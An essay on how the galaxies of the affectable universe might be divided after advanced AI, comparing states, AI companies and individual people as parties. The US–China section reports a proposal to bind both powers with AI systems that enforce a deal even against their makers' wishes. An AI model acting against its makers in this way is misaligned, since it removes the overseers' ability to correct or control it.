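The UN General Assembly gives each of its 193 members one vote. If each also received one share, the figures would look strange. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the population of India in 2025 at about 1.464 billion and that of Tuvalu at about 9,500. Divided among its people, Tuvalu's share would come to roughly 10,900 galaxies each. India's would come to 0.07, or one galaxy for every 14 people. The ratio is

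1,464,000,000 ÷ 9,500 ≈ 154,000.

Tuvalu is an extreme case, but the 97 least populous members, which by the UN's figures have less than 4% of the world's people, would together receive just over half of everything.

The UN Charter bases the organization on the sovereign equality of its members. Defenders of equal shares can cite this principle, but it concerns legal standing. Tuvalu has the same right as India not to be invaded, and nobody infers that it should have as much land. A better argument for equal shares is that they would protect small states, which would otherwise have to trust large ones. But a guaranteed minimum would protect small states just as well and require much less than half the universe.

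Equal shares also reward secession. If India's 28 states each became a party, there would be 220 parties, and those 28 would together hold 12.7%, up from India's 0.5%. The 50 American states could reach 20.7% in the same way. The Soviet Union tried something similar when the UN was being set up, asking for a seat for each of its sixteen republics. It got three, one for the whole union and one each for Ukraine and Byelorussia, neither of which had its own foreign policy.

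### Population and Penrose's square root

The obvious alternative is to weight each state by its population *N*:

share of state *i* = *N*ᵢ ÷ (sum of all *N*).

Under the proportional rule with population as the measured claim, every state receives about 2.4 galaxies per inhabitant, and a state gains nothing by splitting. Since a state's share then depends only on how many people live there, the rule raises the question of why the state should be the party at all.

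The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed something in between in *The Elementary Statistics of Majority Voting* (1946), written when the UN was new. A state's voting power should be proportional to the square root of its population:

weight of state *i* = √*N*ᵢ ÷ (sum of all √*N*).

Penrose wanted to give every citizen the same influence over a world assembly. If each country holds a referendum to instruct its delegate, and every voter independently picks yes or no with equal probability, one person's vote decides the outcome only if all the others are tied. With *N* voters, the chance of this is about √(2/(π*N*)), which is one in 1,250 for a million voters and one in 12,500 for 100 million. Because the chance in the larger country is a tenth of that in the smaller one, its delegate needs ten times the power for citizens of both countries to have the same chance of deciding what the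 assembly does.

Applied to shares of 20 billion galaxies, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | India | United States | Tuvalu |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one share | 0.5% (0.07 galaxies per person) | 0.5% (0.3 per person) | 0.5% (10,900 per person) |
| Square root of population | 4.6% (0.6 per person) | 2.2% (1.3 per person) | 0.01% (about 250 per person) |
| Population | 17.8% (2.4 per person) | 4.2% (2.4 per person) | 0.0001% (2.4 per person) |

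Under Penrose's rule a Tuvaluan still gets about 390 times as much as an Indian. That looks hard to justify if states hand the galaxies out to their citizens, because the rule equalizes influence over decisions, not property. It makes more sense if each state keeps its share whole and its citizens vote on how to use it. A citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote, multiplied by the number of galaxies the vote controls, is then the same in every country.

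Square-root weights give people equal influence only if they vote as if they were tossing coins. But voters in one country read the same news, follow the same parties and often share a religion, so they lean the same way. A nation of 100 million is then about as likely as a nation of one million to split 55 to 45, and the chance that a single vote decides the result is proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the population. Equal influence then requires weights proportional to population. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the square-root relationship against American and European election results in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004). They rejected it and found that the chance of a decisive vote was roughly proportional to 1/*N*.

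The argument also depends on governments doing what their voters tell them. It leaves some reward for splitting, since a state that breaks into four equal parts doubles its total weight. India could raise its share from 4.6% to 8.8% by splitting this way. Some constitutions combine population with equality of states, including the American compromise of 1787 and the European Union's double majorities, but they do so for voting.

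### Weighting by use or contribution

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how Intelsat, the organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, gave members votes according to how much they used the system. The founding agreements of 1964 used estimates of international telephone traffic and gave the United States, which had about 6% of the world's people, 60.1% of the votes. The estimates also included domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which raised the American total because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

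The agreements limited the combined votes of all later members to 17% and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5%. The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen important kinds of decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes to get its way. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If a dispute over certain matters, such as budgets and launches, lasted more than 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5%, which those three countries could supply without the Europeans.

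These terms were temporary. The other members had accepted American dominance in return for a promise to renegotiate, and the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% regardless of use. They also separated parties from signatories. Countries had one vote each in an Assembly of Parties, while votes in a Meeting of Signatories were weighted by use. The American signatory was COMSAT, a private company created by the US government and owned half by telephone carriers and half by the public.

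Intelsat shows that a dominant state will sometimes accept less control than it could seize. The United States had the technology and the money to build the network alone, but it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to permit ground stations. Intelsat is a weaker model for dividing ownership, because a country with 1% of the votes could still use the satellites, while owning 1% of the galaxies would give it no access to the rest. Basing shares on measured use would also encourage states to launch probes early just to increase their share.

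A more recent plan for states to develop AI together uses several criteria to divide shares. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would give the United States 52% of the equity and votes. The other founders, which are close American allies and countries essential to making chips, would get 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that stop training frontier AI models of their own, half split equally and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23%, but only countries could vote.

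If all 193 UN members qualified for the reserved 10%, India would receive about 0.9% of the total and Tuvalu less than 0.03%. The US share per person would be about 240 times India's. Forethought calls its small group of founders "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that it may be the only feasible alternative to letting one country decide everything. The plan concerns equity in an AI project, but if that project came to control the settlement of space, space might be divided in much the same proportions.

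### Rawls, Beitz and Pogge

So far the case for states has been practical. The philosopher John Rawls gave a moral argument for a similar choice of parties in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). In Rawls's earlier work on justice within a country, imaginary representatives choose the rules of society without knowing whether they speak for someone rich or poor. For international justice, Rawls repeats the exercise with representatives of peoples, who do not know how large, strong or rich in resources their people is. They agree to treat each other as free and equal, keep treaties, stay out of each other's affairs, respect human rights and help societies too poor or disorganized to govern themselves decently, but they do not agree to equalize wealth.

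Rawls had two main reasons for not representing persons directly. The first was toleration. A world agreement between individuals, each regarded as free and equal in the liberal sense, would in effect require every society to become liberal, and Rawls thought that some societies without liberal institutions deserve to be left alone if they consult their members and respect basic rights. The second was responsibility, since land and resources tend to deteriorate unless a definite group has to look after them and live with the consequences.

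Charles Beitz had attacked an early version of this view in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979). He argued that nobody deserves the natural resources, such as oil, that happen to lie in their country. Representatives who did not know what resources their own country had would therefore insist on sharing the benefits. Beitz also argued that trade and investment tie the world into one system of cooperation. Rawls held that inequalities within such a system must benefit its worst-off members, and Beitz thought this requirement should apply across borders too.

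Thomas Pogge's *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples* (1994) replied to a lecture that Rawls later expanded into *The Law of Peoples*. Pogge asked why the representatives of peoples should care only about having just institutions at home. He argued that if they also cared about how well their members lived, they would reject rules that allow vast inequality between countries. He suggested that peoples keep control of their natural resources but pay a tax on what they extract, with the proceeds going to the world's poor. He thought about 1% of world output would make a large difference.

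Rawls answered that a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and hardly at all on its resources. Japan is rich despite having few resources, while Argentina has struggled despite having many. Rawls also imagined two countries that begin equally wealthy. One industrializes and saves, while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second, since both had chosen freely. He thought the duty to help poor societies should stop once they can run their own affairs, and he had little objection to Pogge's tax if it had a similar stopping point.

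This answer has some force on Earth, but it does not work well for space. Nobody's political culture made the galaxies, and before the first division no people has chosen to leave its share undeveloped. Beitz's argument about unearned resources therefore applies almost perfectly. Good institutions may still matter more than galaxies to how well people live, as a follower of Rawls could say, but that is a reason to worry less about the size of the shares, not a reason for peoples to hold them. The responsibility argument supports having definite owners, but these could be individuals or trusts. Toleration is the strongest remaining reason to give shares to peoples, because some communities may want to settle space together under their own rules.

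Even if Rawls was right, existing governments would get less from his theory than they might hope. He wrote of peoples rather than states because he denied them two traditional powers of states, to wage war for their own advantage and to treat their populations as they please. The agreement excludes aggressive states and those that violate human rights. Rawls also did not infer equal shares from equal standing. Large and small peoples would contribute different amounts to their joint organizations and accept proportional returns.

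### Rulers, citizens and people without a state

International law is much less selective than Rawls and generally accepts whoever controls a country as its government. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), Pogge points out that anyone who seizes power can therefore sell the country's oil and give the buyers valid title. This makes coups more attractive, and the prize would be far larger if it included a share of the galaxies.

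Population weights would probably put more of the future under autocrats than equal shares would, even though they sound more democratic. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research centre that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies among 179 countries in its *Democracy Report 2025*, and these had 72% of the world's people. Autocratic governments would receive about half of the total under equal shares and nearly three quarters under population weights. V-Dem classes India as an electoral autocracy, but others call it a democracy, and counting it as one would lower the second figure to about 54%.

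Rulers have usually had to share some of their country's wealth because they need soldiers, officials and workers. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that loyal AI systems could take over armies and bureaucracies, so that a dictator would have no supporters who might desert. Elected leaders could also come to depend less on their voters if AI did most of the work and paid most of the taxes. The first gains therefore go to whoever controls the government, whichever rule is used to weight states.

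Negotiators could admit only governments that promise their citizens enforceable rights to the proceeds. This would work on weak autocracies, which need the agreement more than the other parties need them. China could refuse and keep whatever it could secure without an agreement, and the other parties would then have to choose between dropping the condition and risking a conflict.

Some people have no government to sign for them. The UN's refugee agency knew of about 4.4 million stateless people at the end of 2024 and believes the true number is much higher. A list of UN members also leaves out the 23 million people of Taiwan. In Forethought's plan for a joint AI project, Taiwan is not a founder despite its central role in making chips, because leaving it out makes Chinese participation more likely.

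Who should count toward a state's population is open to dispute. The UN's figures cover residents, and close to nine out of ten residents of the United Arab Emirates are foreigners. Its government would receive a share for about ten million foreigners to whom it might owe nothing. If the count covered citizens, dual citizens would be counted twice, stateless people would not be counted at all, and governments would have a new reason to grant citizenship to people abroad.

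### The United States and China first

Several proposals begin with an agreement between the two leading AI powers and bring in other states later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty to stop its premature development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) builds the treaty around a coalition led by the United States and China. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the draft is written as a bilateral agreement because those two countries are so far ahead.

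In the AI 2040 scenario, the two governments first agree to inspect each other's data centres. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China would accept because it is behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Other countries join later as observers with almost no voting power. They follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems and some of the wealth, though the two leading countries do not strictly need their participation. Claims on space eventually go to individual people, so the governments that sign first are not the main beneficiaries. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a wider convention, in which any nation that verifiably pauses AI development could send delegates to draft treaties on matters including newly accessible resources in space.

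None of these plans divides space between the United States and China, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives a general argument for agreeing on a division early. It says both powers should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the future to a 20% chance of all of it. They would have to commit before either knows who will win, since the winner will have no reason to share afterwards. MacAskill's essay for Forethought describes one possible bargain, in which China would let the United States develop superintelligence alone in exchange for a verifiable promise to share power and respect Chinese sovereignty.

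Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works through an example. Without a deal, the United States and China each have an even chance of winning outright. The winner gets 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Both sides care about orders of magnitude, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A side with probability *p* of winning then values the gamble as highly as a guaranteed

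10^(4*p*) units.

At even odds this is 10², or 100 units. An equal split gives each side 5,000, fifty times as much. Both would still prefer an equal split even if one had a 92% chance of winning the race.

A stronger side would ask for more. If its chance of winning is 90%, the symmetric Nash solution gives it about 88% of the resources. The gains from a deal also shrink as the odds become more lopsided. After each side gets the least it would accept, 9,800 units are left over at even odds, 6,016 at 90% and 879 at 99%. Forethought shows that the expected surplus shrinks as the race goes on and its outcome becomes clearer. The leader may be tempted to wait for a better position, but the other side can offer it enough to sign now.

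These numbers depend heavily on how much each side dislikes risk, which for states means how much their leaders dislike it. A leader might gladly accept a guaranteed 12% that most citizens would consider a terrible deal, or gamble when most citizens would prefer a guaranteed share. A government that values every galaxy equally has no aversion to risk, so it would favour a deal only to avoid the damage and expense of fighting.

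Enforcement is also uncertain. A side that becomes sure of winning has a strong incentive to break its promise, and sanctions would not deter it. Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow at the same pace and retaliate against small violations, bind themselves with AI systems that carry out the deal even against their makers' wishes, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to police it. Forethought is more hopeful than not, but admits that leaders may find such arrangements too strange to trust. A deal limited to the resources usable within, say, 20 years would be easier to accept, but it would give both sides a reason to race for the strongest position before the next round.

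Real diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen that humans should remain in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

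Other states' shares depend heavily on whether the two leaders sign a deal before anyone else becomes a party. Suppose a third state joins Forethought's example in which the two leaders have even odds of winning the race. The third state has no chance of winning and would be left with 1 unit if the talks failed. If it counts as a full party with the same attitude to risk, the symmetric Nash solution gives it almost 20% of the resources and the two leaders about 40% each. But the leaders can reach a deal without it and keep 50% each, so they have little reason to include it. It would do better to find something that at least one of them needs, as the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines already have.

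## Companies and their owners as the parties

Governments depend on companies for chips, the most capable AI systems and many rockets. People who conclude that companies should have a role in dividing space can mean different things. They may want AI companies to negotiate as parties alongside states. They may want shares to follow the ownership of capital, so that anyone with twice the wealth gets twice as many galaxies. Or they may want whoever reaches a resource first to keep it.

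Each of these claims can be right without the others, and they would give a company very different shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, puts the value of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, at $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. If Anthropic and its rival OpenAI joined the 193 UN members as equal parties, each would get 1/195 of the affectable universe, or about 103 million galaxies. If shares followed capital, Anthropic would get about 60 million, because its value is 0.3% of the world's assets, which are worth roughly $500 trillion. If the first to arrive kept everything, Anthropic would get nothing unless it found a way to launch probes, in which case it might get nearly all the galaxies.

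### Who stands behind a company

The law treats a company as a person that can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name, so thousands of investors can act as one party. The board signs for the company, but in the leading AI companies the people who choose the board are mostly not the people who own the economic value.

OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the company's ownership after its October 2025 reorganization. The figures for Anthropic come from Lichtenberg and from Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*.

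| Holder | Share of the company's value | Control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | 26% of OpenAI | Appoints the whole board |
| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI | No say in board appointments |
| OpenAI's employees and other investors | 47% of OpenAI | No say in board appointments |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders, through one special share | None from that share | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of seven directors |
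| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of Anthropic's seven directors |
| Amazon | 14.6% of Anthropic | No vote |
| Google | 13.4% of Anthropic | No vote |
| All other Anthropic shareholders | About 72% of Anthropic | At most 49.9% of the general vote |

The OpenAI percentages have since shrunk. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. The new investors therefore got 110/840 of the company, or 13%, and the Foundation's 26% fell to roughly 22.6%. By November the company was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

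Anthropic's co-founders also own ordinary shares, about 240 million each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that their special share lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the arrangement for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, and its trustees choose their own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely and notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust.

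If Anthropic received 60 million galaxies, Amazon's stake would entitle it to nearly 9 million, which would belong in turn to Amazon's shareholders. The trust would own none, but the directors that it and the founders elect would decide whether to sign the agreement and whether to pass the galaxies to shareholders or keep them in the company.

Both companies also name humanity as a beneficiary of sorts. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing that preceded the share sale, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct materially affects and "the long-term benefit of humanity". But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company they need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A farmer in Malawi who owns no shares could not sue, even if the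 company's conduct materially affected him.

OpenAI's Foundation has a charitable mission and is very wealthy. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it made about $41 million in grants in 2025, or 0.025% of what it held at the end of the year. It had held equity in this form for only two months by then, so the figure is weak evidence of what it will eventually give, but it does show how much depends on the directors' choices.

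### Extra seats for one country

Companies own parts of each other, which makes equal treatment of them hard to define. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI for a stake of around 6%. If Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic each received an equal share of the future and passed all of it on to their owners, Amazon's shareholders would receive about 1.2 of those shares instead of one.

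Other governments would probably worry more about where the companies are based. If the United States and China are the only parties, and neither has any fallback, the symmetric Nash solution gives each of them half. If OpenAI and Anthropic then join, three of the four parties are American, and China's share drops to a quarter even though nobody has become stronger. China could respond by demanding seats for its own AI companies. Because companies can be founded so quickly, this race to split into more parties would be much faster than one between provinces.

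Like any proportional rule, dividing by capital avoids the problem if each dollar counts only once, as either the company's or its shareholders', and the company passes its share on to them.

### Stars per dollar

*If the stars were given out today* calculates how the stars of the affectable universe would be divided in proportion to private wealth, which totalled about $450 trillion in 2022 according to the bank UBS. With 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, an owner would get about 4.4 million stars for each dollar of wealth. If only the Milky Way is within reach, getting one star would require $4,500 of wealth.

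| Net worth | People | Share of wealth | Galaxies per person, affectable universe | Stars per person, Milky Way only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.5% | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 12.6% | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 39.4% | 6 | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 47.5% | 79 | 400 |
| of whom $1 billion to $50 billion | 2,638 people | 2.5% | about 190,000 | about 930,000 |
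| of whom over $50 billion | 26 people | 0.6% | about 4.9 million | about 24.5 million |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates. The wealth data cover 52 markets, and the averages don't show that many people have debts exceeding their assets and would get nothing. An equal division would give everyone 2.5 galaxies. Under this rule, a person would need about $57,000 to get that many, and the 82% of people with less than $100,000 would get 0.4 on average.

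*If the stars were given out today* suggests that everyone would be satisfied, since even the poorest group would average about three billion stars per person. This is persuasive if people want comfortable lives. It is much less persuasive if they care about what happens in the rest of the universe, or if only the Milky Way is available, because the poorest group would then have one star for every six people.

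The measure is also unstable. Zinner reports that Anthropic's shares, which sold for $83 in the offering, closed at $88.91 on Friday, the second day of trading. If negotiators had set each party's portion of the galaxies that day instead of on the Wednesday before, Anthropic's owners would have received about 4 million more.

### What a galaxy might cost

A market could also allocate galaxies without anyone imposing a wealth rule. The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa guessed in 2026, with low confidence, that an average galaxy would sell at auction for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

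The upper figure, $25,000 per galaxy, assumes that all 20 billion galaxies together are worth as much as everything people now own, which is $500 trillion. Counting only the $260 trillion that people could readily invest would reduce it to $13,000. The lower figure, $250 per galaxy, assumes that buyers pay 1% of world assets in total. If they paid less than about that, Kwa expects that whoever held power a thousand years later would call the auction unfair and reverse the sales, or shoot down the owners' probes.

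At the top price of $25,000 per galaxy, someone with the world's average wealth of about $60,000 could buy 2.4 galaxies, which is close to an equal share, but few people have the average wealth. A low price would not make the division much more equal, because people who do not care about distant galaxies would keep their money and a few enthusiasts could buy enormous numbers. Elon Musk's fortune at the end of 2024 was $432 billion, which would buy 17 million galaxies at the top price, or 0.09% of the total. At $250 each, it would buy 1.7 billion, or 8.6%.

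The estimate depends on people keeping their share of world wealth until the auction. Kwa says it is most likely to fail on this point. If most people cannot invest in assets that grow at the average rate, the very rich or the AIs will end up with nearly everything. Sceptics point out that passive fortunes rarely last, because managers, heirs and revolutionaries take them over. They also argue that capital earns its return by being scarce, so owning today's factories may give people little power once machines can build more machines from raw matter. One reply is that whoever controls more matter and energy in the solar system will still have more military strength, though the auction's outcome would then reflect who was strongest.

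Distance would also affect a galaxy's price. By the time a probe reached the most distant galaxies, the expansion of space would have put them permanently out of contact with Earth. Buyers who want to trade or talk with the rest of civilization would bid up the price of nearer ones.

An auction also needs a seller, so it doesn't avoid the choice between states, companies and people as the parties. If galaxies sell for $250 each, someone has to decide which of them should receive the $5 trillion in proceeds.

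### Relying on the owners' generosity

Scott Alexander is untroubled by the thought of ending up on the wrong side of such a division. In a January 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he pokes fun at well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years left to get rich. He argues that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate, so the worst case in a world of oligarchs is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander would rather people used the last years of the human era to do something worth remembering.

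The arithmetic supports Alexander's claim. Amodei's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price. If galaxies were divided by wealth, those shares would entitle him to around 800,000 of them. If he gave away a tenth of those galaxies, split equally among 8 billion people, each person would get a million stars. Lichtenberg reports that all seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would raise Amodei's gift alone to 8 million stars per person.

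A pledge is still weaker than a share, because the recipients could not enforce it and the giver would choose who receives what and on which terms. The recipients would live very well on their moons but have no say over nearly all of the universe, which would be a loss only if they wanted a say.

### The Windfall Clause

In a 2020 report from Oxford, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding commitment by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large relative to the world economy. The rate would rise in steps, like income tax. In their example, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

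World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the first step begins at about $120 billion of annual profit. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Even a full year of revenue at that rate would be well below the profit threshold. A company whose profit equaled 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion, a little over a tenth of its profit. If its profit equaled half of world output, it would owe 44% of that profit.

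The proposal is appealing because the promise costs a company almost nothing when it is made, since so large a windfall is unlikely. Directors could therefore justify it to shareholders as cheap goodwill. But the promise falls due only after such a windfall, when the company has become powerful enough to ignore a court. The clause is also poorly suited to space because it applies to profit, and a company that sends probes to a million galaxies and sells nothing has no profit to report. To cover space, the clause would have to promise a fraction of the resources themselves.

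No leading AI developer is known to have adopted it. The nearest equivalent was an earlier limit that OpenAI set in 2019, which capped its first investors' earnings at 100 times their investment and gave the excess to the nonprofit. If a stake had grown ten-thousandfold, the nonprofit would have received 99% of it. The 2025 reorganization replaced the limits with ordinary shares and gave the Foundation a right to receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This greatly increased what investors would receive if growth is extreme, the only case in which there would be galaxies to divide, without reducing what they would receive if growth is modest.

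Companies now tend to set aside stock for charity instead of promising profits. Anthropic, for example, has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. This is simpler to enforce than a clause promising profits because the fund already owns the shares, but the percentage does not rise if the company becomes more successful.

### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a 2025 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, proposes that private companies develop advanced AI and that people, funds and governments everywhere buy shares in them, so that more of the world benefits. The home government would regulate safety, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and international agreements would reassure foreign shareholders that nobody will confiscate their stakes. Bostrom admits that the model is very imperfect. He argues that it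 includes more of the world than a secret national project would and that, unlike a new international body, it could work soon because it relies on existing laws and markets.

At their November 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic were worth $2.75 trillion together, or about $344 for every person on Earth. A government could have bought its citizens' proportional share of both companies at that price if enough shares were for sale and its buying did not drive the price up. This would have cost Norway $1.9 billion, around a thousandth of its sovereign wealth fund, and India about $500 billion, an eighth of its yearly output. In the poorest countries, $344 is roughly a year's average income, so the people who already get the least under the other divisions could not afford their share.

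Anthropic's flotation is the closest thing yet to a trial of the idea, and it exposes two difficulties. Early investors had taken much of the gain before the public could buy. Lichtenberg calculates that Amazon had put in about $18 billion for shares worth $161 billion. The public's shares also carry little power. According to the company's filing, holders of the ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. They can only benefit from the company's gains, and they depend on a board that others elect.

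Bostrom's model could fix some of this if governments bought shares for the poor, or if a rule reserved votes for outside owners. Neither change would remove the dependence on the home country. Foreigners who owned half of an American AI company would still have to trust the United States not to nationalize it when it became decisive.

### Keeping what one reaches

American law already lets a company keep the resources it extracts in space, so it does not need to negotiate a share. The Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act of 2015 allows a US citizen who recovers a space resource commercially to own, use and sell it. "Citizen" includes companies organized under American law, and a resource means anything non-living, such as water or minerals. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed similar laws.

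Congress tried to stay within the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids national appropriation. The Act disclaims any American sovereignty over celestial bodies, and it gives title to a resource only once someone has obtained it. A company owns the ice it has dug up but not the crater the ice came from. The Act sets no limit on how much a company may take. A company that took apart an entire asteroid would own all of it, and nothing in the wording excludes doing the same to a planet.

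The Artemis Accords, which the United States and seven other countries signed in 2020, spread this reading. Signatories affirm that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. They may announce temporary "safety zones" around their operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. About 60 countries had signed by early 2026, but China and Russia had not. The Accords are not legally binding. Critics fear that a safety zone around a permanent mine would amount to a territorial claim.

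Companies have done far less than the law allows. In 2020, mainly to establish that such sales are legal, NASA agreed to buy small amounts of lunar soil from four companies, one of which asked for a single dollar. By mid-2025 none had delivered, after crashes, a toppled lander and a bankruptcy.

Extended to other stars, first come, first served would reward something rather arbitrary. Suppose that company A launches probes at 90% of the speed of light, and company B launches a year later at 91%. If A has a head start of *h* years, B overtakes at a distance of

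*h* × *v*(A) × *v*(B) ÷ (*v*(B) − *v*(A)) light-years,

where *v* is each company's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. Here that is 0.9 × 0.91 ÷ 0.01, or about 82 light-years. A gets the nearest few thousand stars, and B gets to everything else first. Even with a ten-year head start, A would lead for only about 820 light-years, a small part of the Milky Way. The rule therefore gives almost the whole universe to whoever has a slightly better engine, and neither side can know in advance which one that will be. This is a good reason for both to prefer a division before launch.

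### How strong is the case for companies?

The best argument for including companies as parties is that a company controlling the strongest AI systems may have its own alternative to an agreement, so a treaty that ignores it could fail. Some forecasters expect AI companies with robot armies to displace governments. Others reply that politicians are good at noticing threats to their power, and that several rival companies would face a single government.

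More of the evidence so far supports the second group. AI companies have no territory, and police and soldiers can reach their data centres. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, the Pentagon tried to rewrite a contract so that it could use Anthropic's AI for "all lawful purposes", and refused to rule out mass surveillance of Americans or killer robots with no human in the loop. Anthropic could object, but a company in that position has to bargain with its own government first. It also needs that government's authorization to operate in space. As long as a state can seize a company, the company's strength is largely part of the state's fallback position, so treating the company as a separate party would count that strength twice.

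The need for investment is a weaker argument for making companies and their owners the parties. Advanced AI needs vast sums, which nobody will provide if they expect to lose the returns. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. But investors paid $83 a share without being promised any part of space, and the prospect of profits on Earth seems to have been enough. An agreement could honour those profits in full and still divide space on some other basis.

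Companies can act fast. A board can approve a contract within days, whereas states negotiated the law of the sea convention from 1973 to 1982 and waited until 1994 for it to take effect. The companies' speed could matter a great deal if space settlement begins as suddenly as MacAskill expects. But a quick deal between companies would not bind governments, and it would have no mandate from the billions of people it left out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued against such an outcome. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported his view that AI should be broadly distributed and not controlled by a handful of companies or governments.

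Companies' capability and speed are reasons to have them sign the commitments that only they can carry out, such as what their AI systems will enforce and whose orders those systems will refuse. A company can sign these commitments without receiving a share of the long-term future. But if a company became strong enough to block any agreement it disliked, the other parties would have to give it a share, and could at most bargain over who benefits from that share.

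## Individual people as the parties

States and companies both say they act for people, so one option is to let people hold the claims themselves. If all 8 billion people are parties of equal weight, each gets 2.5 galaxies regardless of nationality or wealth, and redrawing a border or merging two companies wouldn't change anyone's share. Negotiators would still have to decide who counts as a person and whether people may sell their shares, and most of the disputes are about these two questions.

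### Resources that nobody made

Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race, so landowners owed everyone else a rent. He wanted to use the money to pay each person £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50.

The left-libertarian philosopher Hillel Steiner built a general theory on the same thought in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). Left-libertarians agree with other libertarians that people own their bodies and labour, and therefore whatever they make from materials they rightfully hold. But nobody made the raw materials, so they conclude that everyone has an equal claim to them. In Steiner's version, those who take natural resources must pay the resources' undeveloped value into a global fund, which divides the money equally among all people.

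Suppose people would pay $10 a year to rent an undeveloped galaxy. Once all 20 billion are claimed, the fund collects $200 billion a year and pays each person $25. A person with 2.5 galaxies pays $25 and receives $25. A company with a billion galaxies pays $10 billion, but it keeps whatever it builds there, and building well doesn't raise its rent.

Other libertarians reject the equal claim. John Locke thought people could acquire land by working it if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. His test was whether others end up worse off than if the thing had stayed unowned. A company could pass that test while taking every galaxy outside the Milky Way, since hardly anyone alive would notice. Left-libertarians can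 accept all the same facts about space, but they compare the taking with a fair division, and by that standard everyone else would lose 2.5 galaxies each.

A more practical objection is that galaxies are worthless without probes and AI, so the people who build those should keep the value. This is fairly convincing while only one company can launch. Once many can, probes become cheap and the scarce resource is the galaxies, which no company made. The usual defences of inequality also weaken if AI does all the work, because large fortunes would no longer reward anyone's effort.

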